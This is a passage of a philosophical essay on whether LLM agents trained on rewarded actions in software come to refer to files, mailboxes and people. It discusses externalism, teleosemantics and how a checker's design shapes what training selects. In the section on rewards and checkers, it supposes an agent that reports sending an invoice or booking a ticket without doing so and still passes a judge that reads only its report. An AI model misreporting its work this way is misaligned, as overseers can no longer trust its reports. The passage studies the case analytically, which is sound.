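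Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, tries to explain what happens inside the model. Rhee accepts that reference can pass through text but thinks a causal chain leaves too much unexplained. "Paris" can mean the French capital or a town in Texas, and a model has to pick the right one from the context. Rhee proposes a "referential profile", the organized set of ways in which speakers describe a thing, tell it apart from others, recognize it again and correct each other about it. People build profiles from perception, memory and feeling as well as from talk. A model has only the traces these leave in text, which training turns into stable numerical relations. Rhee calls the result derivative, language-mediated reference.

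An agent needs something like a profile to find the right Dana, such as "client, owes money for March". But a profile does not always pick out what a word refers to. For example, Luke's profile of Peano fits Gödel, even though Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano. Rhee's account therefore seems better at explaining why a model usually gets the right thing than why its words are about that thing.

### Who holds which position

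Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the debate into five positions and adds a sixth. They differ over whether a model has only relations between words or also relations between words and things, and over where the relations to things would come from. The people Søgaard lists include Piantadosi and Hill, who hold that the meaning of a concept lies largely in its relations to other concepts. Baggio and Murphy take a similar view in their reply to Mandelkern and Linzen. Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, wants researchers to compare models' representations with grounded ones instead of relying on thought experiments. Patrick Butlin thinks chatbots can share people's concepts because they learn from the people they talk to. Søgaard doesn't discuss agentic training, but each position has a fairly clear implication for it.

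| Position | Defenders, according to Søgaard | Implication for agentic training |
|---|---|---|
| Models have syntax and no meaning | Searle; Bender and Koller | It adds more syntax, unless the results of actions count as more than form |
| Words relate to other words but not to things | Piantadosi and Hill; Baggio and Murphy | It can improve the relations between words |
| Words refer because the model's internal structure matches the world's | Pavlick | It can make the match closer |
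| Words refer through chains of communication | Mandelkern and Linzen; Koch | It can improve accuracy only |
| Only models trained on human feedback refer | Butlin; Coelho Mollo and Millière | It might create reference, if a checker's verdict counts as feedback |
| Both internal structure and chains matter | Søgaard | It can improve the match, but names already refer |

Søgaard mainly objects that chains make reference too easy to get. Suppose two models complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because it has connected slamming with doors and the other because it has connected Benny with doors. They had the same training text, so an account based only on chains gives no reason to prefer the first. Even a model that had learned only to put a capital letter after a full stop would count as referring on such an account.

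Søgaard also objects to the idea that only models trained on feedback refer. On that view, a model already so good that the feedback changed none of its weights would gain reference, while an identical copy that skipped the training would lack it. Søgaard finds this absurd. The same could happen in agentic training, where the weights don't change if every attempt at a task succeeds. But externalists can hardly find it absurd, since people on Earth and Twin Earth have the same beliefs and their words still refer to different liquids.

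### What agentic training could still improve

If "invoice" already refers to invoices, an agent that attaches a receipt when asked for an invoice has made a mistake about invoices, in the same way that the person who called an elm a beech made a mistake about beeches. Agentic training can make such mistakes rarer, just as a forestry course could help that person tell the trees apart. But it can't give the word its referent, because the mistake is about invoices only if the word already refers to them.

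For "Dana", pretraining doesn't provide the referent either. The training data probably mention thousands of Danas but, unless Okafor is well known, not this one. The model inherits from the data a name that many people share, and the user's own use of "Dana" in the request makes it refer to Okafor. Koch allows that a chatbot can pick up a name from a message and inherit its reference from the person who wrote it, but adds that this reference lasts only for that chat, because most models aren't trained on users' messages. On this account, the agent's "Dana" comes to refer to Okafor when the user sends the request, after both kinds of training have finished.

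### Names that are a minute old

Many names in software have no public history. If a user saves a scan as `scan_0412.pdf` and a minute later asks the agent to send it, the chain that carries the name from the user to the agent has a single link. Other names are generated by programs. A mail program may label a draft "message 48213" and discard the number when the user deletes the draft. A programmer wrote the rule that assigns numbers to messages, and that rule fixes what each number refers to, even though nobody chose the number itself. This case resembles the bank's "SAMUEL".

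An agent can also name things itself. Koch thinks that language models can't introduce a name by pointing at something, since they have no direct contact with the world, but that they might do it by giving a description. An agent with access to a file system has another way, because one command can both create a file and name it. A user who then types "send march_draft_2 to Dana" has borrowed the name from the model. *Technohybridism* (2026) asks the broader question of how a community's use of words changes once people start taking them up from models, and calls this the converse of the usual question.

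The context window (the text the model can draw on at a given moment) therefore seems to supply a short causal chain of its own. Someone saves the file, the harness lists the folder, the listing includes the name because the file is there, and the model puts the name into its next command. The chain ends with the session unless the harness has saved notes for later.

A lucky guess has no such chain. An agent that never looked in the folder might still produce `/home/user/invoices/2026-03.pdf`, because people often name invoices that way. If the file exists, the harness opens it. Nothing about the file led the model to that path, so the case is somewhat like the ants, although one could say that the path works as a description, "whatever is stored here". A second agent that read the listing would produce the same path, open the same file and get the same reward. Externalists would have to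 say that the two agents' outputs refer in different ways, or that one of them doesn't refer, and a checker that looks only at the outcome couldn't tell them apart.

New names also make it harder to separate accuracy from reference. Koch requires something to keep later uses of a name in line with earlier ones, and he thinks developers provide it by training models on large bodies of text. That training does less to keep uses consistent within a single session. A model that has read an email thread about two Danas can start by using the name for one and drift to the other. If agentic training penalizes the drift, it strengthens the continuity that Koch makes a condition of borrowing a name. An externalist could reply that people also mix up their acquaintances and still refer to them, but people have intentions to rely on, and Koch's argument was supposed to work without intentions.

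### What a model can learn from text alone

Externalism requires little of a speaker, so even if a model's words refer, the model may know a lot or a little about the things they refer to. Christopher Manning of Stanford gives the example of the shehnai, an Indian wind instrument (Manning (2024), in *Meaning and Intelligence in Language Models*). Someone who has only read a passage about shehnai players performing at a wedding knows less about the instrument, in some ways, than someone who has held one, but also knows something about its place in Indian weddings that the other person may not.

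Text carries a surprising amount of information about how things are arranged. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) mentions two of the older results. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues reported that models trained on text recover part of the structure of human colour perception. A model's states for similar colours lie close together, though nothing in its state for "red" looks red. In 2024, Gurnee and Tegmark recovered coordinates in space and time from models' activations using probes, which are simple classifiers or similar tools trained to read a property from those activations.

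Søgaard thinks such matches can support a weak kind of reference, provided the model uses them, and suggests that they suit colour words while chains suit names. This division seems sensible, because no training text mentions Okafor or Lindqvist, so the model has no map that includes either of them.

Text is a poorer source on bodily experience. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared four models' ratings of about 4,400 words with human ratings from two existing collections, one with 829 participants and the other with 3,500. Seven of the 18 scales covered properties not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete a word is. Six measured how much people experience the thing through a given sense, and five measured how much they experience it through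 actions of a given part of the body, such as the hand or foot. Each model received nearly the same instructions as the participants and rated the words four times.

Xu and colleagues then asked whether a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no evidence that it did.

| Model | Training data | Other scales (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
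|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The two models trained only on text reached the human level on none of the 22 comparisons about senses and movement, and on just six of the other 14. GPT-4 did much better. Its gains over GPT-3.5 were largest on scales that correlate with vision in people's ratings. This correlation accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM. Training on images may well be the reason, but the models in each pair also differed in ways their makers hadn't disclosed.

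Those models are old, and newer results are more mixed. Chlapanis and colleagues tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. When asked to rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as colour, touch, movement and emotion, the best model had a correlation with people's ratings of about 0.76, against an estimated ceiling of 0.89, and larger models did better. When asked what came to mind for abstract nouns, no model got above 0.37, against a ceiling of about 0.97, and larger models weren't reliably better. The models gave more word associations and fewer feelings than people did. They apparently have much of the information but don't use it as people do.

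Neither study measures reference, since a person blind from birth can refer to red things but would rate some words differently from sighted people. The ratings aren't a clean measure of experience either. When Xu and colleagues first asked the models about senses and movement, the models answered that they had no bodies, so the team asked instead how much "human beings" experience each thing. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* also cites a study in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved models' scores, and suggests this training may have reorganized how the models represent words. Training on a table of numbers can therefore close part of the gap without giving a model any contact with the things the words refer to.

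### Could acting in software fill the gap?

Acting in software would probably not help much with the words on which text-trained models did worst. The movement scales concern the hands, feet, mouth, torso and head, and an agent that outputs "click at 1140, 86" doesn't move any of these. Screenshots might help with how things look, as images seem to have done for GPT-4, but an agent could get the same help from pictures without acting.

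Software's own vocabulary is more promising, since people also know a folder or a Send button mostly from a screen. Xu and colleagues suggest that models may do badly on movement partly because people seldom describe it in writing. The same may be true of using software, since few people describe how a menu closes when they click outside it. An agent can learn this by trying. Xu and colleagues didn't test whether this applies to software. They recommend using smaller, open models to compare what prediction, labelled examples and learning by interaction each contribute.

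## The view that rewarded action gives internal states the job of tracking the world

An externalist can say that an agent's word "menu" referred to menus before the agent learned by trial how to close one. A third position, called teleosemantics, gives trial and reward a larger role. It holds that a state inside a system represents a thing if the system has that state because the state helped it keep track of the thing in the past. If this is right, a model's training history helps determine what its states represent, and rewarding the model for reaching the right file could give some of those states a referent they didn't have before.

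### The frog and the fly

Ruth Millikan, David Papineau, Fred Dretske and others developed the idea in the 1980s, mostly with animals in mind. The standard example is a frog whose visual system triggers a tongue strike at small, dark, moving objects, which are usually flies. If the object is a BB pellet, the same brain state occurs and the tongue shoots out, but the frog gets nothing to eat. The state seems to misrepresent the pellet, and a theory of reference has to explain how that is possible.

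The simplest causal theory, on which a state represents whatever causes it, can't account for misrepresentation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. Both cats and small foxes cause her state, so on the simple theory it represents "a cat or a small fox" and she has made no mistake. Whatever causes an apparent error becomes part of what the state represents. A state that can't be wrong about cats is hardly a belief about cats, so a theory that doesn't allow misrepresentation doesn't explain reference either. Similarly, if the agent's state represented whoever received the message, the agent could never pick the wrong Dana.

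Teleosemantics uses the notion of a function to explain how a state can be in error. A heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping blood kept past hearts, and the animals that had them, in existence. A damaged heart still has that function but fails to perform it. Similarly, earlier frogs with the fly-detecting state survived because the state usually occurred when food was in front of them. Pellets also cause the state, but they don't help explain why frogs have it, so a strike at a pellet is a mistake. Philosophers still dispute what the state represents. On Millikan's theory, it represents "frog food" rather than "fly", because flies helped earlier frogs by being food.

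In many of these theories, what a state represents depends on what it makes an animal do. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau gives the example of monkeys that run into trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. The calls represent leopards, eagles and snakes because each response suits that danger. A language model is roughly similar, since some of its layers turn a directory listing into an internal state and later layers turn that state into an action. By this standard, a state that makes the agent attach a certain PDF is correct if the task requires attaching that PDF.

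Processes other than evolution can also supply functions. Dretske thought that conditioning could give an internal state the function of indicating something in an animal's surroundings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later held that some form of learning is necessary for the kind of content that explains behaviour. This matters for language models because their states come from training.

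### Two conditions for a language model

Coelho Mollo and Millière apply these theories to language models. In the final version of their paper, published in February 2026, they say that a system's states are grounded if they have suitable causal and informational relations to the world and if a history of selection gave them the function of carrying that information.

The first condition is fairly easy to meet. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, and the causal chain can be much longer. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but their thoughts about it derive from people who have. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a language model as one more link in such a chain. But information is too common to be enough for representation. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, as Cojocariu points out, and nobody thinks they represent it.

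The second condition is harder to meet, because a language model's function seems to be predicting tokens. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer by distinguishing proximate from ultimate functions. The proximate function is to predict the next token, and success at it depends only on language. An ultimate function is something the model is supposed to achieve by producing tokens, such as giving true answers, and success at it can depend on things outside language. For an agent, the proximate function might be to output "click [1582]" and the ultimate function to send the invoice.

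They think that training on human ratings can give a model's internal states an ultimate function. If raters reward true answers, training preserves internal states because they carry information that helps the model produce those answers. A false answer then fails by a standard that comes from the model's own history. The model doesn't have to be accurate for this to work. Prey animals often run from predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed predator, but the state that makes them run is still about predators.

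The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that a "relatively marginal procedure" could determine whether a model's states are about anything, since pretraining accounts for most of what the model can do. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that what makes a model capable is a separate question from what makes its states refer. Both the objection and the reply could also be made about agentic training.

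Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that two identical models could differ in whether they refer, which Søgaard found absurd. They accept this even in a more extreme case, where an untrained model's random weights happen to match a trained model's exactly. On their view, the untrained model's states would refer to nothing because they have no history, though a brief period of further training would begin to give them one. It follows that testing a model's behaviour and inspecting its weights cannot establish that its states refer unless one also knows how it was trained.

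They find the right kind of history in a 2020 experiment, in which Hill and colleagues trained an agent in a simulated 3D room. The agent first looked at unfamiliar objects and received a text such as "This is a dax" for each. The objects then changed places, the agent got an instruction such as "pick up a dax", and the reward depended on whether it did so. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that this agent learned to represent the names of the objects through a function that involves its virtual world. (Whether a function acquired in a simulation extends to the real thing is another matter.)

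In their 2026 blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar point about recent robot models trained on images, language and movements together. They argue that at least some of these models' states persist because they help choose actions that make the world "come out a certain way". In that respect, an office agent trained on the outcomes of its clicks is more like these robot models than like a chatbot.

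### Exploited correspondence

A different relation is the starting point for Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* A structural correspondence is a mapping $f$ from internal states to outside things that preserves a pattern of relations, so that

$$R(a, b) \text{ holds inside} \iff S(f(a), f(b)) \text{ holds outside}$$

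In a rat's brain, for example, certain cells each respond to one place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to excite each other. Several models of how rats plan routes assume that the brain uses this map. Such correspondences are easy to find, since almost any structure matches some other structure under some mapping. Williams therefore holds that a correspondence grounds a representation only if the system exploits it, and gives two tests for whether it does.

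An internal relation passes the test of causal sensitivity if the system's processing depends on it. Slight differences in colour between neurons would fail, even if the pattern of shades happened to match something outside the head, because nothing in the brain responds to the colour of a neuron. For language models, Williams cites work by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who studied how a model answers questions about capital cities. They found that the model went from "Poland" to "Warsaw" by adding a particular vector, and that adding the same vector to the state for "China" could produce "Beijing". Adding the vector had no effect in 37% of cases, and often it only moved the right city up the model's list of candidates. Still, this is evidence that relations between the states affect what the model outputs.

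A system passes the test of success relevance if it succeeds because its internal structure matches a structure outside it. Distances between states in a frog's brain might match the distances between some asteroids, but that wouldn't help explain how the frog catches flies. Applying the test requires knowing what counts as success, which can be unclear for a language model. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, few people hear about it, and nobody retrains the model, which still answers "Warsaw". The model now fails if its task is to name the capital, but it still succeeds if its task is to produce the most likely next word, because most people still write "Warsaw".

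Williams uses the model's training history to decide between these descriptions, following the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Shea holds that a behaviour succeeds when it produces the kind of outcome that helped to stabilise it in the past, whether through natural selection, an individual's survival or learning from feedback. Pretraining stabilises probable continuations, whether or not they are true, so a purely pretrained model that answers "Warsaw" succeeds. Training on human ratings also penalises false answers for being false, so a model trained that way makes a mistake when it gives the same answer.

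Knowing the task doesn't settle which structure a model uses, however. To predict a likely word, a pretrained model might first work out the real capital, or it might use only word statistics. Williams suggests adjusting a model's states to match either real geography or word statistics more closely, and seeing which change improves its performance more. The experiment needs cases in which the two differ, as they probably do for Australia, which texts may mention more often with Sydney than with Canberra. Chen and colleagues did part of this in 2023, when they pushed two models' states away from a city's true coordinates and found that the models got worse at naming its country. But they didn't try the same with word statistics, and they scored the answers for truth although both models had only learned to predict text.

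Williams focuses mainly on text-only models. A footnote describes a system that acts in a web browser as an "intermediate case", but the paper doesn't discuss such systems further. Researchers could easily apply the two tests to them. To test causal sensitivity, they could alter the internal state that corresponds to Okafor's row in the address book and see whether the message goes to somebody else. To test success relevance, they could give the agent folders that break patterns common in text, such as one where `invoice_final.pdf` is older than `invoice_v2.pdf`.

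Agents routinely face the Kraków situation. Poland's capital has been the same for centuries, but a folder's contents differ from one task to the next, so the right answer to one task is often wrong for the next. A checker that inspects the folder penalises an agent for relying on what is usually true. This gives agentic training an advantage over training on geography questions, provided the builders don't reuse one folder so often that the model can memorise its contents.

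### The argument for agents

Together, these ideas suggest the following argument about a model trained on the invoice task.

1. The checker inspects the file or the mailbox, so the reward depends on its condition.
2. The updates keep internal states that help the agent to pass the check.
3. Some of these states help because they carry information about the file or the mailbox.
4. A state that training keeps because it carries information about a thing has the function of tracking that thing.
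5. A state that carries information about a thing and has the function of tracking it refers to that thing.

If all five premises are true, some of the agent's states refer to the file or the mailbox. The argument doesn't show that any of them refer to Dana Okafor, because no checker inspects her. Showing that would require another argument, such as one based on the chain of speakers that externalists rely on.

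The argument assumes that the checker inspects the file. This is true when a program opens the saved PDF or searches the Sent folder, but not when a judge reads only the agent's closing message, because the reward then depends on what the agent wrote there. Training pipelines use both kinds of check, so the argument applies to only some agents, and it may apply to a single agent on only some of its tasks.

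Strictly, updates keep a disposition to form useful states rather than the states themselves, because training changes weights and the states come and go as the model runs. Updates are also imprecise, since NorthCUA's method reinforces every token in a successful attempt, including any that contributed nothing. Over thousands of tasks, useful steps should appear in successful attempts more often than useless ones, but some useless habits will survive. In biology, too, some traits spread because they happen to accompany a useful one, and biologists don't attribute a function to those traits.

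Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that training only ever teaches a model to predict tokens, so they would deny that the updates select for anything else. This treats the model's immediate function, predicting tokens, as its only one. The nerves that drive the frog's tongue only carry electrical pulses, but they are also part of a system for catching food.

Whether some internal states help the agent because they carry information about the file is an empirical question. If the client always came first in the training address books, an agent could pass every check by choosing the first Dana, without any state that distinguishes a client from an accountant. Even without such a shortcut, the states that help may track the text of an observation or the behaviour of the checker, since both normally change when the file does.

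Other critics think functions are too easy to acquire. Kryszak, replying to Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, pointed out that engineers also tune industrial controllers so that their internal states guide successful behaviour, and asked how language models differ. One answer is that an engineer usually understands the controller and picks its settings directly, whereas no one picks a model's internal states. Kryszak anticipated this answer and doubted that it matters, since people judge the success in both cases. A defender of teleosemantics could also accept that a well-tuned controller has states with some very simple content, which seems tolerable because having such states doesn't imply understanding anything.

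Floridi and colleagues would probably reject the last premise. They could accept that an agent has states with the function of tracking a file and still deny that these states have meaning, because they think meaning requires experience and a place among people who give reasons. Wolfgang Stegemann, another commenter on the blog post, similarly objects that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that adding causal complexity changes nothing in principle. The argument's conclusion is about reference, so his objection counts against it only if reference requires understanding. An externalist such as Koch could accept all five premises and add that the agent's word "invoice" would refer to invoices even without rewarded action.

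### Selection by people and selection by programs

Two critics accept that training selects internal states but deny that it selects them for tracking the world. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that current language models have trouble meeting the selection condition. It concludes that the features of pretrained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning then redirects these features towards the beliefs people express in texts and in annotations of a model's outputs.

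The Kraków case shows why someone might think so. A rater who hasn't heard about the new capital will reward "Warsaw" and mark down "Kraków", so the reward follows the rater's belief rather than the fact. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that raters' beliefs are mostly true and depend on the facts, so the model is still connected to the world through them. This is a good reply if the question is whether the model gets information about the world. It is less convincing about what training selects for, because raters with the same beliefs would have given the same ratings even if those beliefs had been false.

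Cojocariu similarly objects that a language model's selection history is connected to the world only through raters. A frog whose detector misfires goes hungry, so the frog is selected by the same world that its states are supposed to track. A rater instead compares a piece of text with the rater's own beliefs, and the model receives only a number. According to Cojocariu, teleosemantics has always depended on an unstated condition that selection must occur in a medium that puts the system in contact with what it represents. This condition didn't need stating while the theory was about frogs and bees, because every animal meets it.

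A reward that depends on the state of a program works differently. Write $y$ for the text the model produces, $b$ for the rater's beliefs and $s_{\text{end}}$ for the condition of the software when the attempt ends. Then, roughly,

$$R_{\text{rating}} = f(y, b) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{check}} = g(s_{\text{end}})$$

If the agent attaches a receipt by mistake, a checker that opens the attachment gives it 0, whatever the agent reports. The score doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs about the PDF, which perhaps no person has ever opened. So for files and messages, the ICML paper's conclusion about human beliefs doesn't seem to apply to this part of the training. It still applies to the earlier stages, in which a model like NorthCUA's imitates recorded examples, and to any task that a judge scores by reading.

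People still decide what counts as success. The person who wrote the check specified that "Dana" means the client in this task and entered Okafor's address. If they had entered Lindqvist's by mistake, the training would have rewarded the agent for writing to the accountant. So $g$ reflects its author's beliefs, although its value on a given attempt depends on the software. A state that registers whether the PDF is attached could owe its function to the PDF, but one that connects the word "Dana" with the client owes its function partly to the person who wrote the check.

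A goal set by someone else may not be a problem. A police handler decides which substances a sniffer dog should find and rewards it for finding them, but the internal state that makes the dog sit is presumably about the drug, not the handler's opinion of it. Cojocariu could answer that the dog was in contact with the world long before it met the handler, while a language model had no such earlier contact.

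Cojocariu objects that language models are selected for producing suitable language, whereas an animal's states are selected for coping with a world in which mistakes can be fatal. A child may learn the word "hot" by getting burnt. Agentic training selects for success at a task rather than suitable language, but failing the task does the model no harm. On the usual account of functions, though, a trait has a function if what it did explains why it persisted, and this doesn't require failure to cause harm. Cojocariu is right that the theory became credible because of cases in which failure did cause harm. That is a reason to be cautious about extending it to agents, but it doesn't show that the extension fails.

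The ICML paper also argues that a system can deal competently with the world without having states that are about the world, at least when that competence is understanding. If the same holds for office work, the fact that an agent always sends the right invoice doesn't show that any of its states are about invoices.

### Starting without any meanings

In 2007, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi (first author of the categorical analysis of language models) proposed that action can supply meaning. They offered this "action-based semantics" as a solution to Harnad's problem. Two years earlier, they had reviewed fifteen years of attempted solutions and found that each assumed some of the meaning it was supposed to explain. They therefore required that the agent start with no meanings, whether innate or supplied from outside, a condition they call "zero semantic commitment". The agent may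 have sensors, motors and the ability to compute.

Taddeo and Floridi's agent has two parts. The first acts in the environment, and each action corresponds to an internal state. The second doesn't interact with the environment, but receives the first part's internal states and attaches a symbol to each. For example, when a robot turns left, it is in a certain state, the second part labels that state, and the state becomes the symbol's first meaning. Taddeo and Floridi also describe how a population of such robots might come to share symbols through a process like evolution.

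This proposal makes action as central as the argument for agents does, but it leaves out reward. Taddeo and Floridi say that the purpose of an action has no direct influence on the meaning it generates, since a purpose set by a designer would bring in meaning from outside. This makes misrepresentation hard to explain. If a symbol means whatever state the robot was in when it acted, it is unclear what would make a later use of the symbol wrong, much as the simple causal theory couldn't explain what was wrong with Joan's belief about the fox.

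A pretrained model fails the condition because, before it ever acts in software, it has learned from an enormous amount of writing by people who meant something by their words. Floridi and colleagues describe what a model learns from this writing as patterns in how humans describe the world, and any meaning in those patterns came from outside the model. Agentic training also relies on outside meaning, since the instructions are in English and the person who wrote the checker knew what an invoice was. Even a model that began with random weights and learned only from rewards would arguably fail, because the reward reflects somebody's purpose, so the condition, taken strictly, excludes all agentic training.

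This matters most if the question is how meaning can arise where there was none. The condition is then reasonable, and training a pretrained model to send email can't answer the question, just as watching adults learn French can't show how humans first came to have language. It matters less here because Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether a model's states have meaning of their own, and they allow that meaning to have come from people who already had it. Children also depend on others in this way, since they learn most of their words from adults.

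An internal state that first helped a model predict text can also acquire a new function later. Penguins' flippers evolved from limbs selected for flight, but flight is no longer their function. Some biologists and philosophers explain this by saying that recent selection determines a trait's function. On that account, a state that pretraining built to predict the word after "invoice" could acquire the function of tracking a particular kind of file, if rewards for handling such files now maintain it. It is difficult to tell when this has happened, because the state might look the same whether the text, the rewards or both determine what it refers to.

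## Does the reward select for the object, the report of it or the checker?

When the agent succeeds at the invoice task, the email arrives in Okafor's mailbox, the mail program shows "message sent", and the checker returns a pass. In training, these three events nearly always occur together. An internal state that tracks one of them would help the agent about as much as a state that tracks another, so the rewards would maintain either one. If a state represents what training selected it to track, the agent's success alone may not settle whether that state represents the email, the message on the screen or the checker's pass.

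Philosophers raised the same objection to teleosemantics when its examples were animals. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), a book that adapts theories of reference to AI systems, mentions the worry that behaviour and evolutionary history don't determine exactly what a creature represents. The flies that earlier frogs ate were small, dark and edible, so selection for catching flies was also selection for striking at small dark things.

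Millikan replies that the frog's state is about food because food explains the frog's success, and this argument can be adapted to the agent. If the checker opens Okafor's mailbox, the email's presence there explains the reward, and the agent would have earned the same reward if the mail program had never shown its line. This favours the email over the line, but not over the verdict, which explains the reward at least as well because it comes between the email and the reward. But the model normally doesn't see the verdict, which comes after its last action, so nothing inside the model can respond to it during the attempt, and a state can at most anticipate what the checker will accept.

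The answer also depends on what the checker inspects. Suppose the agent always ends by reporting that it sent the invoice, whether or not it did. Wolfe's *Agentic World Models* gives a similar example of an agent that writes "Your plane ticket is booked!" without having booked one. The table shows how three kinds of check would treat the invoice agent in four situations.

| What happens | Line "message sent" | Check of Okafor's mailbox | Check of the Sent folder | Judge that reads only the agent's report |
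|---|---|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | appears | pass | pass | pass |
| The email bounces | appears | fail | pass | pass |
| The email arrives, but the mail program freezes before showing the line | missing | pass | pass | pass |
| The agent never presses Send | missing | fail | fail | pass |

The rewards can distinguish between the candidates only in situations where the columns differ. They couldn't do so if every training attempt were of the kind in the top row, where all the columns agree.

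### What it costs to merge two states of the world

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, makes this idea exact for models that predict text. Take a finite set of conditions the world could be in, such as "delivered" and "bounced". An encoding $p$ assigns each condition an internal code, and it merges two conditions if it assigns them the same code. In a given context $c$, which is a piece of text to continue, each condition makes some next tokens more likely than others. A model that has merged two conditions can do no better than predict the average of the two distributions. The lowest loss it can reach is

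$$L^*(p) = H(Y \mid C, W) + \mathbb{E}_c\Big[\sum_x \pi_x \, \mathrm{JS}_x(c)\Big]$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the next token $Y$ that remains even when the model is given the context $C$ and the condition $W$. The second term is the extra loss from merging conditions. Here $\pi_x$ is the probability that the world is in one of the conditions with code $x$, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence $\mathrm{JS}_x(c)$ measures how much the next-token probabilities differ between those conditions. The divergence is zero if they don't differ and positive otherwise, so the extra loss is zero exactly when the merged conditions give the same next-token probabilities in every training context.

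Suppose that delivered and bounced are equally likely, and that some training texts include a later search of Okafor's mailbox. The search shows "message found" with probability 0.95 if the email was delivered and 0.05 if it bounced. (A filter might have removed a delivered email, or the search might turn up an older copy.) A model that keeps the conditions apart can predict 95% or 5%, as appropriate. A model that merges them has to predict 50% every time. Writing $h(q)$ for the uncertainty, in bits, of a yes-or-no outcome with probability $q$, the cost of merging is

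$$h(0.5) - \tfrac{1}{2}h(0.95) - \tfrac{1}{2}h(0.05) \approx 1 - 0.29 = 0.71 \text{ bits}$$

This is a large increase in loss for one prediction. But if only one prediction in a hundred is of this kind and the others don't depend on delivery, the average increase is about 0.007 bits. A perfect predictor would still keep the distinction. If nobody in the training texts ever searched the mailbox, and nothing else in them depended on delivery, the model could merge the two without any increase in loss.

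Real models aren't perfect predictors, and a small gain may not be enough to preserve a distinction. Dalla Riva also considers a model that minimises the sum of its prediction loss and a penalty $\beta$ for each bit of complexity in its encoding. Separating two equally likely conditions adds one bit, so in this example keeping the distinction lowers the sum only if $\beta$ is below about 0.007. Dalla Riva doesn't claim that ordinary training minimises this sum, but the analysis suggests that models would lose rare distinctions first.

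A small experiment in the same paper shows that whether a model learns a distinction can depend on its training text. Dalla Riva trained tiny models on code and measured how much better they predicted real code than code with its brackets shuffled. The difference was about zero (−0.002) when all brackets were removed from the training code, 0.46 when a tenth of the code had brackets, and 0.78 when all of it did. No labels marked which code was valid.

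The theorem is about which conditions a model must distinguish, not what its states refer to. If a bounce notice arrives after every bounce and at no other time, a state that tracks the notice separates delivered emails from bounced ones perfectly. The training texts would favour tracking the bounce over the notice only if they included bounces without a notice, or fake notices like those spammers send, and the text that followed depended on what really happened to the email.

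### When a reward depends on the difference

Dalla Riva proves the theorem for next-token prediction and doesn't extend the full result to rewards. A simple case with rewards is easy to work out, but the set-up and numbers below aren't from that paper.

Suppose the agent's first email bounces half the time, and the agent receives a notice when it does. After the first email, the agent can either stop or send the invoice again, and a second email always gets through. The checker opens Okafor's mailbox and gives a reward of 1 if it contains exactly one copy of the invoice, and 0 otherwise. An agent that distinguishes a delivery from a bounce stops after a delivery and resends after a bounce, so it always earns 1. An agent that doesn't distinguish them has to follow the same policy in both cases. If it always stops, it fails after every bounce, and if it always resends, it leaves a duplicate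 after every delivery. Either policy earns 0.5 on average, and so does choosing at random.

Now suppose the checker only looks in the Sent folder for at least one email to Okafor with the right attachment.

| | Checker opens Okafor's mailbox | Checker looks only in the Sent folder |
|---|---|---|
| Agent separates delivered from bounced | 1 | 1 |
| Agent merges them | 0.5 | 1 |

With the Sent-folder check, both agents get a reward of 1 every time, so the reward doesn't select for the distinction. A stricter check could even select against it. If the Sent folder had to contain exactly one copy of the invoice, an agent that sensibly sent it again after a bounce would fail.

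Something similar could happen when builders handle details for convenience. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a collection of desktop tasks, checking programs run commands to inspect the software's state, and the reward is the share of checks that pass. This seems close to checking the object itself. But before the checks run, the harness tries to save the agent's work in applications where saving matters. If developers trained an agent this way, it could score as well when it forgot to save as when it remembered, so it would not learn the difference between a saved file and an unsaved one from the reward.

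Rewards also select for fewer distinctions than prediction does. Prediction training favors tracking any difference that changes the text that follows, while reward training favors tracking only differences that change what the agent should do. Whether Okafor reads the invoice in the morning or the evening might affect the wording of the reply, but it doesn't affect the reward if the task ends when the email arrives.

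### Observations that don't count towards the loss

Standard agentic training does not apply both kinds of pressure. The record of an attempt contains many observations that a model could learn to predict, but developers leave them out of the loss with a mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks which tokens the model produced. For example, the tokens in a search command get ones, and those in the search result get zeros.

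Developers have good reasons to mask the environment's output, which means excluding it from the training loss. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which describes an agent that queries databases, warns that training on the returned rows would reward the model for memorising the contents of particular databases. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says that an incorrect mask "quietly poisons everything", because the algorithm would treat the environment's output as if the model had chosen it.

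The mask limits how far Dalla Riva's theorem applies. The theorem covers pretraining, in which the model may well have read about bounced emails and what people did next. But when a mailbox search appears in the record of an agent's attempt, the model isn't penalized for predicting the result badly, so the 0.71 bits never enter the loss. At this stage, distinguishing delivered from bounced emails helps only if it improves the agent's actions and the checker registers the improvement.

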